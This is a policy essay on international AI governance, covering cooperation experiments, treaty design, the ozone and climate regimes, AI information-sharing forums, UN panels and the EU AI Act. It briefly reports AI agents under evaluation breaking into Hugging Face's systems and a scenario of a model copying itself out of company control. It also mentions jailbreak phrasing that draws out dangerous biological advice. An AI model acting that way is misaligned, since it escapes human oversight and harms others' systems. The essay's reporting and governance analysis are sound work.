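*One Step at a Time* (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015) reports an experiment on gradual steps with 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing in July 2010. Participants played in anonymous groups of four and could not communicate. In each period, everyone received 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to a common project. If all four gave, each got twice the stake back. If anyone did not give, those who had given lost their stake.

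The groups differed in their stakes over the first six periods. Eighteen groups had a stake of 14 points throughout. Another eighteen had a stake of 2 for six periods, then 14. In the eighteen gradual groups, the stake rose by 2 points each period, from 2 to 12, and reached 14 in the seventh. All groups then played six periods at the highest stake, which was 12 instead of 14 in two of the eighteen sessions. Players did not know the later stakes in advance.

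| Stakes in the first six periods | Success in period 7 | Success in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Low, rising gradually | 66.7% | 61.1% |

A group succeeded if all four members gave. A check with ten more groups, which started at the high stake with a larger show-up fee, showed that the points people had already earned did not explain the result.

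When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of people who gave fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40, because one defector was enough to make a group fail. Groups that had failed once hardly ever recovered. The evidence that gradual steps work better than a high start is strong, since a difference that large would arise by luck less than one time in a hundred. The evidence that they work better than a small start followed by a jump is weaker, at about six in a hundred, and comes from only 36 groups. Asher and colleagues registered the study in October 2015, five years after the sessions, so we can't tell from the registration which analyses they had planned.

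The game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma because nobody could gain by betraying the others. People held back only because they feared that someone else would. At every stake, giving was worthwhile for anyone who thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that the other three would all give. Yet over 90 percent gave at the low opening stake and about 60 percent at the high one, which suggests that small stakes made people more confident in each other. A crisis hotline resembles this game, since neither side gains much by ignoring a call. A limit on frontier AI is different because a government could secretly break it to get ahead.

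People's confidence in their partners also didn't last when the groups changed. After twelve periods, the experimenters assigned everyone to new groups. People from the gradual groups were at first more likely to give (86 percent versus 74 percent), but the difference disappeared after one period with partners who had had different experiences. A habit of cooperation among seven friendly governments might be just as fragile when an eighth joins.

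The closest thing to a replication was a May 2013 session at Xiamen University, which also asked participants what they expected of each other. Their choices were in line with those expectations, which in turn followed earlier results. With 24 participants, the session was far too small to retest whether gradual steps work.

Other experiments on starting small mostly used different games, and their results are less uniform. In Andreoni and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, pairs played two rounds and could divide a fixed total of stakes between the rounds. Pairs earned most with a little over a third of the stakes in the first round. With much less than that, even players who planned to cheat later had little to lose by cooperating at first, so their cooperation was no evidence of good intentions. Participants gradually discovered which split worked best. In the later games, they also earned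 about 10 percent more when one of the players had chosen the split than when a computer had. Proposing sensible stakes is itself a sign of good intentions, so a schedule that governments negotiate might likewise work better than one a secretariat gives them.

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports an experiment on whether people do better when they can take small steps. In one version of the game, players could trust a partner a little, somewhat or fully, while in the other they could trust fully or not at all. The experiment had 684 participants and compared the two versions in four pairs of treatments. Small steps raised joint earnings in only one pair, where trusting paid relatively little and three of every eight partners were computers that always defaulted. In the other pairs, most people were willing to trust fully from the start, and small steps brought no benefit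 or lowered earnings, much as the trial did in the example with a probability of 0.9.

*Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) compared small, growing investments with a single investment and other arrangements, and reported mixed results. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, a 2021 conference abstract, reports that the player extending trust earned more when stakes began small. On balance, small steps seem most useful where betrayal is a serious possibility. Betrayal is a greater risk between the United States and China than between Canada and Japan, which may lose more from delay than they gain from testing each other.

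### Good compliance with easy promises

Governments mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that universal compliance with an easy first agreement doesn't show that it is a sound basis for a demanding second one, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less and switch to easier music. Counting wrong notes would suggest that rehearsals don't matter, just as high compliance can make enforcement seem unnecessary when governments sign only undemanding treaties.

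They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent consider lowering them together. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A deep treaty is therefore not a scaled-up copy of a shallow one, and the result about miniatures doesn't apply. At an interest rate of 5 percent, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even threatening permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

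In a staged plan on AI, perfect compliance with the first stage may be very weak evidence that a government is trustworthy. If a government promises to publish test results that its companies already publish, it will keep the promise whether or not it is trustworthy. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, players likewise learned little about their partners when the first round was too small.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, attribute most violations to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, and economic or social changes outside a government's control, rather than to calculated cheating. Their remedies are technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and transparency, which deters cheating by making discovery likely. If they are right, an early exchange that trains testers and clarifies terms removes real causes of later violations. Downs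 and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that shallow treaties do no harm in themselves. They doubt only that the same methods will be enough when the incentive to cheat is much larger.

Another reply, which doesn't rely on good faith, is that a shallow agreement can produce the records that a deeper one needs. Governments can't enforce a 50 percent cut in anything until they have agreed how to count it and know how much there was to begin with. Downs and colleagues also admit that their measure of depth is crude, since it requires a guess about what states would have done without the treaty. A critic can therefore dismiss almost any success as shallow.

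The objection seems right about what compliance proves, but it does less to weaken the case for easy first steps. Negotiators can ask what a government that intended to cheat later would do in the first stage. If it would act exactly as an honest government would, its compliance isn't evidence of trustworthiness, though the step may still be worth taking for the data or training it provides.

### Admitting members in stages

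A plan can also start with few members. In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that agreements which begin with a few committed states and admit others later tend to become deeper than those that begin large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the logic with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote on a common limit, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most willing states join, the third state's much stricter preference wins.

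Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to do the same thing. If an agreement can set a different limit for each state, adding a reluctant member doesn't weaken anyone else's obligation, and leaving it out only loses its contribution. He points out that the Kyoto Protocol gave its members different emission limits.

Trade offers some support for the original argument. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper, looks at the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, both of which work by consensus. Each increased trade among its members most when it had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more countries joined. This could be because consensus became harder to reach, but the first members may also have been the countries with the most to gain.

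In AI, whether to start with a small group depends on the kind of rule. A redline is the same for everybody, so a small group can probably agree on a longer list of redlines than a large one. Reporting duties can vary with how much advanced AI a country develops, so there is little reason to keep willing countries out. In either case, a small group has to include the countries that matter. According to Gilligan, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had only 29 states and the European Community as members when it came into force in 1989, but they accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it restricted.

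### Ozone and climate

Governments have twice tried to address a global environmental problem by adopting a general convention with no binding limits, then a protocol with limits, then revisions, and the results were very different.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| General convention | Vienna, 1985: research and exchange of information | UN convention, 1992: rich countries aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 |
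| First binding limits | Montreal, 1987: industrial countries halve CFCs by the late 1990s | Kyoto, 1997: industrial countries cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| Later steps | Full phase-out by 2000 (agreed in 1990), then by 1996 (agreed in 1992); a group of substitutes added in 2016 | Paris, 2015: each country sets its own target and renews it every five years |
| Treatment of outsiders | Restrictions on trade in the chemicals | No trade restrictions |
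| Outcome | About 99 percent of the controlled chemicals phased out | Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels more than 60 percent above 1990 |

The ozone and climate treaties began in much the same way, so the sequence can't explain why one succeeded. CFCs had a few large producers, who found substitutes within years, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Trade restrictions made it expensive to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries got about ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped pay for the change. Members could also vote by qualified majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without every parliament having to ratify the change. Under Kyoto, China and India had no limits, the United States never ratified, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target.

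Kyoto also illustrates the shallow-agreement objection. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and by 1997 the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third, so it complied without doing anything. The ozone regime was perhaps a bit shallow at first too, since the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But a complete phase-out went well beyond what most countries had been planning.

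In the ozone case, the early steps seem to have mattered because they gave governments a place to meet and, from 1987, a procedure for acting quickly on new scientific findings. This benefit is more modest than the one in Watson's theory, but easier to plan for. Growing trust was probably not the main reason cooperation increased. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and the evidence against CFCs became much stronger over the next few years.

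Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers. The UN panel's estimate of computing power implies that a treaty between just the United States and China could cover most of the activity, but it would need both countries. Their rivalry doesn't necessarily rule out such a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both produced CFCs and joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, though CFCs were never central to their competition the way AI is to competition between the United States and China.

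The comparison between AI and CFCs is weakest on substitutes. Countries could replace the CFCs in refrigerators with other chemicals, but much of what makes an advanced AI model dangerous also makes it valuable. Governments could also measure CFCs in tonnes, while they have no agreed unit for a model's capabilities. Rich countries took eleven years after the Vienna Convention to phase out CFCs, and although that was fast for diplomacy, the same timeline would be very slow for AI.

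Some narrower rules are closer to the ozone case. If governments agreed that public models must refuse to give detailed help with making pathogens, most users would lose almost nothing, and every government would have its own reasons to comply. A cap on the capability of the best models would be more like the climate treaties, because the countries that matter most would have to give up a lot and any country that stayed out would benefit. Like nuclear arms treaties, it would also need a way to check compliance that doesn't depend on trust.

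## Exchanging information and practices

The ozone treaties began with research and the exchange of information, two years before countries agreed to use fewer CFCs. Governments have started in much the same way on AI. Several exchanges are running, and none first required a common definition of AI or an agreement on risk. But most of what they cover is information that nobody had much reason to hide.

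### Who supplies what, and why suppliers hold back

| Exchange | Who supplies the information | What they supply | What others can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD policy observatory | Governments | Descriptions of their AI policies | Drafting rules at home |
| OECD incident monitor | Journalists, without meaning to | News stories about harm from AI | Spotting patterns of harm |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies | Accounts of how they manage risk | Comparing developers, setting terms for suppliers |
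| International AI Safety Report | Scientists | A review of research on general-purpose AI | Giving governments common facts |
| UN scientific panel | Scientists | Yearly reports and short briefs | Preparing the UN's Global Dialogue |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, civil society | Statements of position | Finding out who agrees with whom |

Governments would rather describe a new policy than an old one that failed, and they don't want to reveal weaknesses in their own systems to rivals. Companies have commercial reasons for silence. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that a company that commits to act on particular warning signs loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The benefits of such openness are also spread across society, while the company bears most of the burden.

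Suppose ten developers each know of one dangerous flaw that affects all their models. When a developer publishes a flaw, every developer gains 1, including the publisher, but the publisher also loses 3 through embarrassment and lost advantage (both figures are invented). Publishing therefore leaves a developer 2 worse off, whatever the others do, so it keeps quiet. Yet if all ten published, each would gain 10, lose 3 and end up 7 better off. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, so an exchange that relies on voluntary sharing will mostly receive information that developers lose little by giving.

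### Policies, incidents and company reports

The OECD's policy observatory, a public website opened in 2020, listed more than 1,000 AI policies from about 70 countries by 2023. An official drafting rules for hiring software can look up what other governments have tried. Governments can contribute easily because the policies are already public, but readers will learn less about which ones failed. The OECD also shares expert work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group that grew out of the G7. In early 2025 Kerry and colleagues counted 44 governments in the combined partnership.

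Since 2023 the OECD has also monitored AI incidents by searching news stories automatically. If a chatbot gives harmful advice and a newspaper writes about it, the case is likely to appear. A dangerous result from a company's internal test won't appear unless somebody leaks it. In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common reporting format with 29 criteria, which would let a Japanese regulator compare its own cases with Canadian ones.

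Companies write the reports under the G7's Hiroshima process themselves, by answering an OECD questionnaire about how they find and reduce risks. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Kerry and colleagues counted 49 governments beyond the G7 in a "Friends Group" that supports the code of conduct behind the reports. A government with no testing body of its own can use the reports to learn what large developers do and demand the same from its suppliers. But reporting is voluntary and the OECD doesn't check the answers. The companies that volunteer probably have better practices than those that don't, so the reports may make the industry look more careful than it is.

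It is unclear whether the seven governments in the FCAI ever built the shared library of sandbox results that the 2021 proposal recommended (R7). Kerry and colleagues left the library out when they listed the proposal's main areas again in 2025. The closest equivalent is in the EU, where the AI Act requires national authorities to report on their sandboxes every year and the European Commission to put information about them in one place online. Regulators in Singapore or Canada may read it, but the Act makes no provision for their results. If the wider library doesn't exist, it is probably because no government wanted it enough to pay for it and run it, since it didn't depend on any other step.

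### Two scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report originated at the United Kingdom's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, in which experts review published research on general-purpose AI and its risks. The first full edition, published in January 2025, warned that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. As a review, the report depends on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

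The UN General Assembly created a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers more topics than the Safety Report, including jobs, schools, culture and human rights, but not military AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

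The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its yearly reports. The first covered an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the panel's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't consider the uncertainty reassuring.

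The UN panel can work this fast partly because governments don't approve its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments take six to seven years. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. In negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted a weak version of this government role, while rich countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 experts work mainly for such companies in the United States.

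A government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science later. The AI panel is probably right to give up that advantage. An assessment of AI that took six years would be useless by the time it was published, and government approval of the IPCC's summaries did not stop emissions from rising.

### The Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at over 4,200 people. On the opening day, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported about 1,500 delegates in *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). The two figures may cover different groups of people.

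Governments attended the meeting, but EJIL: Talk! finds little common ground in their written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. The statements also offered little on where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. Access to the technology, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that looked likely to produce commitments. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by China's state news agency on the close of the meeting, lists calls for cooperation but no commitments.

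Governments' interest in the subject has grown. In September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Agreement has not increased, however. Fifteen months after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, a UN committee divided over a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI, which included support for the panel and the Dialogue. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The critics included the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Japan, six of the seven members of the FCAI.

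Some of the objections were about procedure, so the vote doesn't prove that these governments have turned against the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second session, due in New York in May 2027.

### Tiered access and delayed release

Some of the most useful safety information would also help an attacker. If a test report explains how someone got a model to assist with a pathogen, other developers can use it to fix similar weaknesses, but anyone else who reads it can try the same method. Mengesha concludes that any workable exchange of such material needs tiered access, controlled means of sharing, or delayed release.

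*Tiered access* gives different recipients different amounts of detail. Suppose a developer discovers a way to phrase questions that makes its model give dangerous biological advice. The public could learn that the developer had found and fixed a weakness of this kind. Regulators in partner countries could learn how serious it was and which models it affected. Only a few vetted testers would receive the actual wording. *Delayed release* eventually gives everyone the details, but only after developers have had time to fix the problem. Security researchers often do this with ordinary software, commonly giving the maker 90 days before they publish.

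Both remedies reduce what a developer loses by speaking up. In the example with ten developers, suppose a developer can tell just three trusted others about its flaw, and that it loses 0.5 by doing so instead of 3. If the information is still worth 1 to each of the four, the developer has a reason to share, because it gains a net 0.5. The four together gain a net 3.5, half of the 7 that the industry would gain if the developer published the flaw, which it wasn't going to do.

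Delaying disclosure of a flaw helps only if somebody can fix it in the meantime, and a developer can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Tiered sharing will tend to give the most detail to close allies with good security, leaving rivals and countries with few experts with the least detailed version. An incident channel between the United States and China would probably have to rely on that version, at least at first.

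### Starting with a few partners

Mengesha's March 2026 paper is mainly about what happens after safety measures fail. Leading developers have published policies on when they would hold back a model, but they have said much less about what they would do after something went wrong. Regulators and cloud companies don't know what to expect from them or from each other. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and proposes a registry of plans to fill it.

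The registry would work in four steps. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies then each file a plan describing what would make them act and what they would do. The registry's staff compare the plans to find gaps. They might find, for instance, that a developer is counting on a cloud provider to shut down servers within an hour, while the provider intends to wait for a court order. Finally, drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

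Mengesha argues that global agreement on this is unrealistic for now because rivals don't trust each other and their regulators have different priorities. The work should start with national registries, arrangements between two countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, groups of developers, or single sectors. These don't need identical rules, but their procedures should be compatible so that they can join up later.

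Mengesha relies mostly on analogies to nuclear regulators, who share a scale for classifying accidents, and to the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain outbreaks within a set time. Experiments also offer some support. In games where players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe, cooperation collapses if they don't know how much is enough. Learning what others plan to do might reduce a similar uncertainty among developers, though filed plans wouldn't show them where the real danger lies.

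The claim that lasting arrangements often begin locally is plausible but hard to assess, since people remember the local arrangements that grew and forget the ones that didn't. Mengesha also admits that organisations may file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out. One proposed remedy is a bond that an organisation forfeits if it doesn't follow through. Governments would probably need new law for that, so a registry with penalties would go well beyond exchanging information and practices. The minimum version could begin at once, with a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

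### A network or a central body

Kerry and colleagues (2025) prefer many overlapping forums to a single structure that could fail all at once. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on loosely connected organisations to set its technical rules. They also argue that small groups of like-minded, wealthy countries can move faster than large bodies, which bureaucracy and rivalry slow down. They acknowledge that the internet is also a warning, because its openness helped harmful material spread and engineers had to add much of its security afterwards.

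UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI have called for a central body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Part of the argument is about fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying in a July 2026 speech that "every nation needs a seat at the table". In a network of clubs, most countries live with the results of meetings they did not attend, and a small foreign ministry can't send experts to a dozen forums. But a central forum has its own barriers to entry, as Zambia's complaint illustrates, and UN members have been reluctant to give a central body much power. In 2024 they turned down a proposal for the UN Secretariat to manage a fund for building AI skills and capacity in poorer countries.

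For exchanging information, the case for a network of forums is stronger than the case for a central body. Two overlapping scientific reports waste some effort but do little harm, and a government that won't talk in one forum may talk in another. A few things would still be worth centralising, such as the format for incident reports and a contact point for urgent warnings. The case for a central body is stronger for binding limits, because a country that prefers laxer rules could otherwise choose a forum that has them.

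China has now added its own centre, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the members. Together with China, these account for all 29 signatories, so neither the United States nor any EU country signed.

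According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. Xinhua's reports don't include a budget, voting rules or first projects. It is also unclear whether the agreement has taken effect since July, so in late 2026 WAICO is best described as founded but unproven.

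In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's planned design with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each on how far it emphasises sovereignty, development and openness over rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue together 0, and the Hiroshima process −1.5. Among established multilateral bodies, they found none that both put development first and let any state join without a test of shared values. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in June 2026, before the signing. They could judge several of the other bodies and agreements by finished legal texts but had to judge WAICO by its founding statements, so its score reflects what China promised rather than what WAICO does.

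WAICO exposes a weakness in the argument for a network. Multiple forums can back each other up only if they share information, and two groups that rarely talk would lose most of that benefit. WAICO does have some links to other forums, since Brazil and Serbia have also belonged to GPAI and every WAICO member can attend the UN Dialogue. WAICO could be useful even if it never shares anything with the G7, because many of its members need help with skills and computing power more than they need reports on frontier risks.

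### Whether exchange led to anything deeper

The G7's work with the OECD is the best example of exchange leading to further cooperation. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study networked AI. The OECD took up the work and turned it into the AI principles of 2019, which 44 countries adopted and the G20 used for its own declaration. GPAI followed in 2020, with 15 members, to help put the principles into practice. Kerry and colleagues argue that this shared understanding helped governments agree faster after ChatGPT appeared, for example on the Hiroshima code of conduct.

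Exchange came first here, but it is harder to show that it caused the rest. ChatGPT had alarmed every government involved, and they might have agreed on a voluntary code without it. Kerry and colleagues are also not neutral observers, since one of them, Andrew Wyckoff, used to run the OECD directorate that worked on the principles. The result is still fairly limited, because companies report on a voluntary code and no government has given up any control over its own rules. The AI safety institutes may be an example of more demanding cooperation, because some of them moved from comparing methods to testing models together.

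American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they issued no joint statement and the effort stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that future delegations should include both senior officials and technical experts.

The two cases differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The G7 countries were allies, while the United States and China were rivals. The G7 also gave each task to the OECD, whose permanent staff turned discussions into documents that the next group of officials could use, whereas the Geneva meeting left nothing comparable. Rivals could copy this use of permanent staff.

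MacCarthy and Schonander want a new dialogue between the two countries to be a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. They don't think it should aim for a treaty or cover export controls. The exchange would be worth having if it prevented one serious accident, even if it never led to a deeper agreement.

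## Common definitions, risk classes and prohibited uses

Exchanging information doesn't change each government's rules. To bring those rules closer together, Kerry and colleagues proposed a common definition of AI (R3), common principles (R2), agreement on risk (R4) and redlines (R5), which build on the other three. Five years later, the definitions have largely converged, but the EU and the United States are further apart on risk than in 2021. The seven governments have no joint list of redlines, though the EU alone now bans ten uses of AI.

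### How the definition converged

In 2021 each of the seven governments had its own definition of AI, and several compared machines with people. Canada's definition covered technology for tasks that would "ordinarily require biological brainpower", which, read literally, includes a pocket calculator. Japan's contract guidelines defined AI as machine learning and related software, which excluded older systems built from hand-written rules. Kerry and colleagues wanted a broader definition because developers increasingly combine techniques, and a definition tied to one technique is soon outdated and easy to get around.

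They suggested building on the OECD's work. The OECD had adopted a definition in 2019 and replaced it in November 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The final Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024, follow the new wording closely. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.)

| | OECD, 2019 | EU draft, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe, 2024 |
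|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Software using listed techniques | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Must it infer how to produce outputs? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is "content" an output? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
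| Autonomy | Varies | Not mentioned | Varies | Varies, as part of the core definition | Varies |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Possible, not required | Varies |

Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its last ten years of recruitment. The tool learns a pattern from past choices without being told what a good candidate is, so under the 2019 text its maker could argue that no human had defined the objective. Including "implicit" objectives removes that argument. Adding "content" makes it clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators.

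The word "infers" narrows the definition. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only applies rules people wrote, such as a spreadsheet that rejects every applicant without a driving licence. The definition does cover a model that has learned from past hires to prefer people with licences. It also covers some systems without machine learning, if they infer conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, and models that stop learning once released.

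American law has kept the older wording. Congress put a version of the 2019 text into a 2020 law on AI research, and President Trump's January 2025 order on AI refers to that law. The gap has limited importance because the 2020 law mainly organises research and federal programmes, while in the EU a company's legal duties can depend on whether its product "infers".

The definition is therefore the step that went best, though it did not happen as proposed. The OECD revised its definition just in time for the EU's law and others copied it, rather than the seven governments acting jointly.

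But a common definition of AI only settles which products a rule could cover. Later definitions in the law determine what a company must do, and those are still changing. Under the AI Act, some AI in regulated products is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows this term so that software has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that warns of failing brakes would qualify, but software that makes the car more comfortable would not. So two countries could share the OECD's definition word for word and still disagree about which car software is high-risk.

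### A hiring tool under European and American rules

The European Commission considered only two classes in 2020, high risk and low risk, while a German ethics commission had proposed five. The EU's AI Act has four. It bans uses with *unacceptable* risk. It allows *high-risk* uses if the maker and the user meet a long list of duties. For *limited* risk, the main duty is to be open with people, for instance by telling them they are talking to a machine. Everything else is *minimal* risk and carries almost no new duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that depend more on the model than on its use.

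Suppose a French employer wants a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs and recorded interviews. If the tool reads emotions from applicants' faces, that feature falls under the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which the Commission's guidance extends to recruitment. Without that feature, the tool is allowed but high-risk, because the Act's Annex III lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The employer must assign someone competent to oversee it and tell applicants it is in use. A chatbot that only answers applicants' questions about the job would be limited-risk, and a spelling checker for job advertisements would be minimal-risk.

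These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. When negotiators reached the deal, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that the date for AI in products such as machinery would be 2 August 2028.

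According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons were that technical standards, national authorities and procedures for checking products were all late. This reverses the arrow on the 2021 map from agreement on risk to standards. The EU agreed on risk classes first, then found that companies could not easily comply without the standards.

In the United States, the same tool has no risk class. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes four kinds of work. An employer *governs* by deciding who is responsible for the tool, *maps* who could gain or suffer from it, *measures* how it performs, and *manages* the results by fixing the tool, dropping it or accepting the risk. The framework advises stopping when a risk is unacceptable, but the organisation decides which risks are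 unacceptable.

In an invented example, the tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that American agencies adopted as a warning sign in 1978. An employer following the framework would probably find the gap, but the framework doesn't require any particular response. The AI Act also sets no minimum ratio, but it requires the maker to look for bias, act on it and keep the evidence for the authorities.

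Now suppose that the company's own recruiters, working without the tool, shortlisted 30 men and only 15 women. The tool is biased, but it's an improvement. Kerry and colleagues wrote that governments might differ over whether to compare AI with the status quo, and that failing to use safe, well-established AI could itself be irresponsible. Under the American method, the improvement could count as a reason for using the tool, but in Europe the tool would still be in the high-risk class.

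Since 2025 the two sides have moved further apart. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day in office. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases where a practice disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate, the kind of harm in the hiring example. That July the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and in December 2025 another order set up a task force to challenge states' AI laws in court. The federal government still classifies its own AI by risk. Under an April 2025 memorandum, agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" systems. One that screened job applicants would probably qualify, though private employers using such a system have no similar federal duty.

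The other five governments did not follow the EU either. Canada's bill to regulate "high-impact" AI died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Japan passed an AI law that year without risk classes or fines, and in December Australia dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. The United Kingdom and Singapore relied on existing laws and guidance. The seven governments agree on a risk-based approach only in the weak sense that riskier AI deserves more care, which nearly everybody accepts, and they never adopted common risk classes.

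### What the EU bans

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover AI that:

- manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause them significant harm;
- exploits someone's age, disability or poverty in the same way;
- scores people on their behaviour or character, leading to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicts that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them;
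- builds face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- uses biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifies people at a distance in public places, live, for the police, except in cases such as a search for an abducted person or a terrorist threat.

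The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act contained only four prohibitions. The ban on manipulation was hard to draft because, as Kerry and colleagues pointed out, many consumer products manipulate people to some extent without deserving a ban. The final text requires significant harm for the ban to apply. Legislators also extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to companies.

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also added two more bans, one on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

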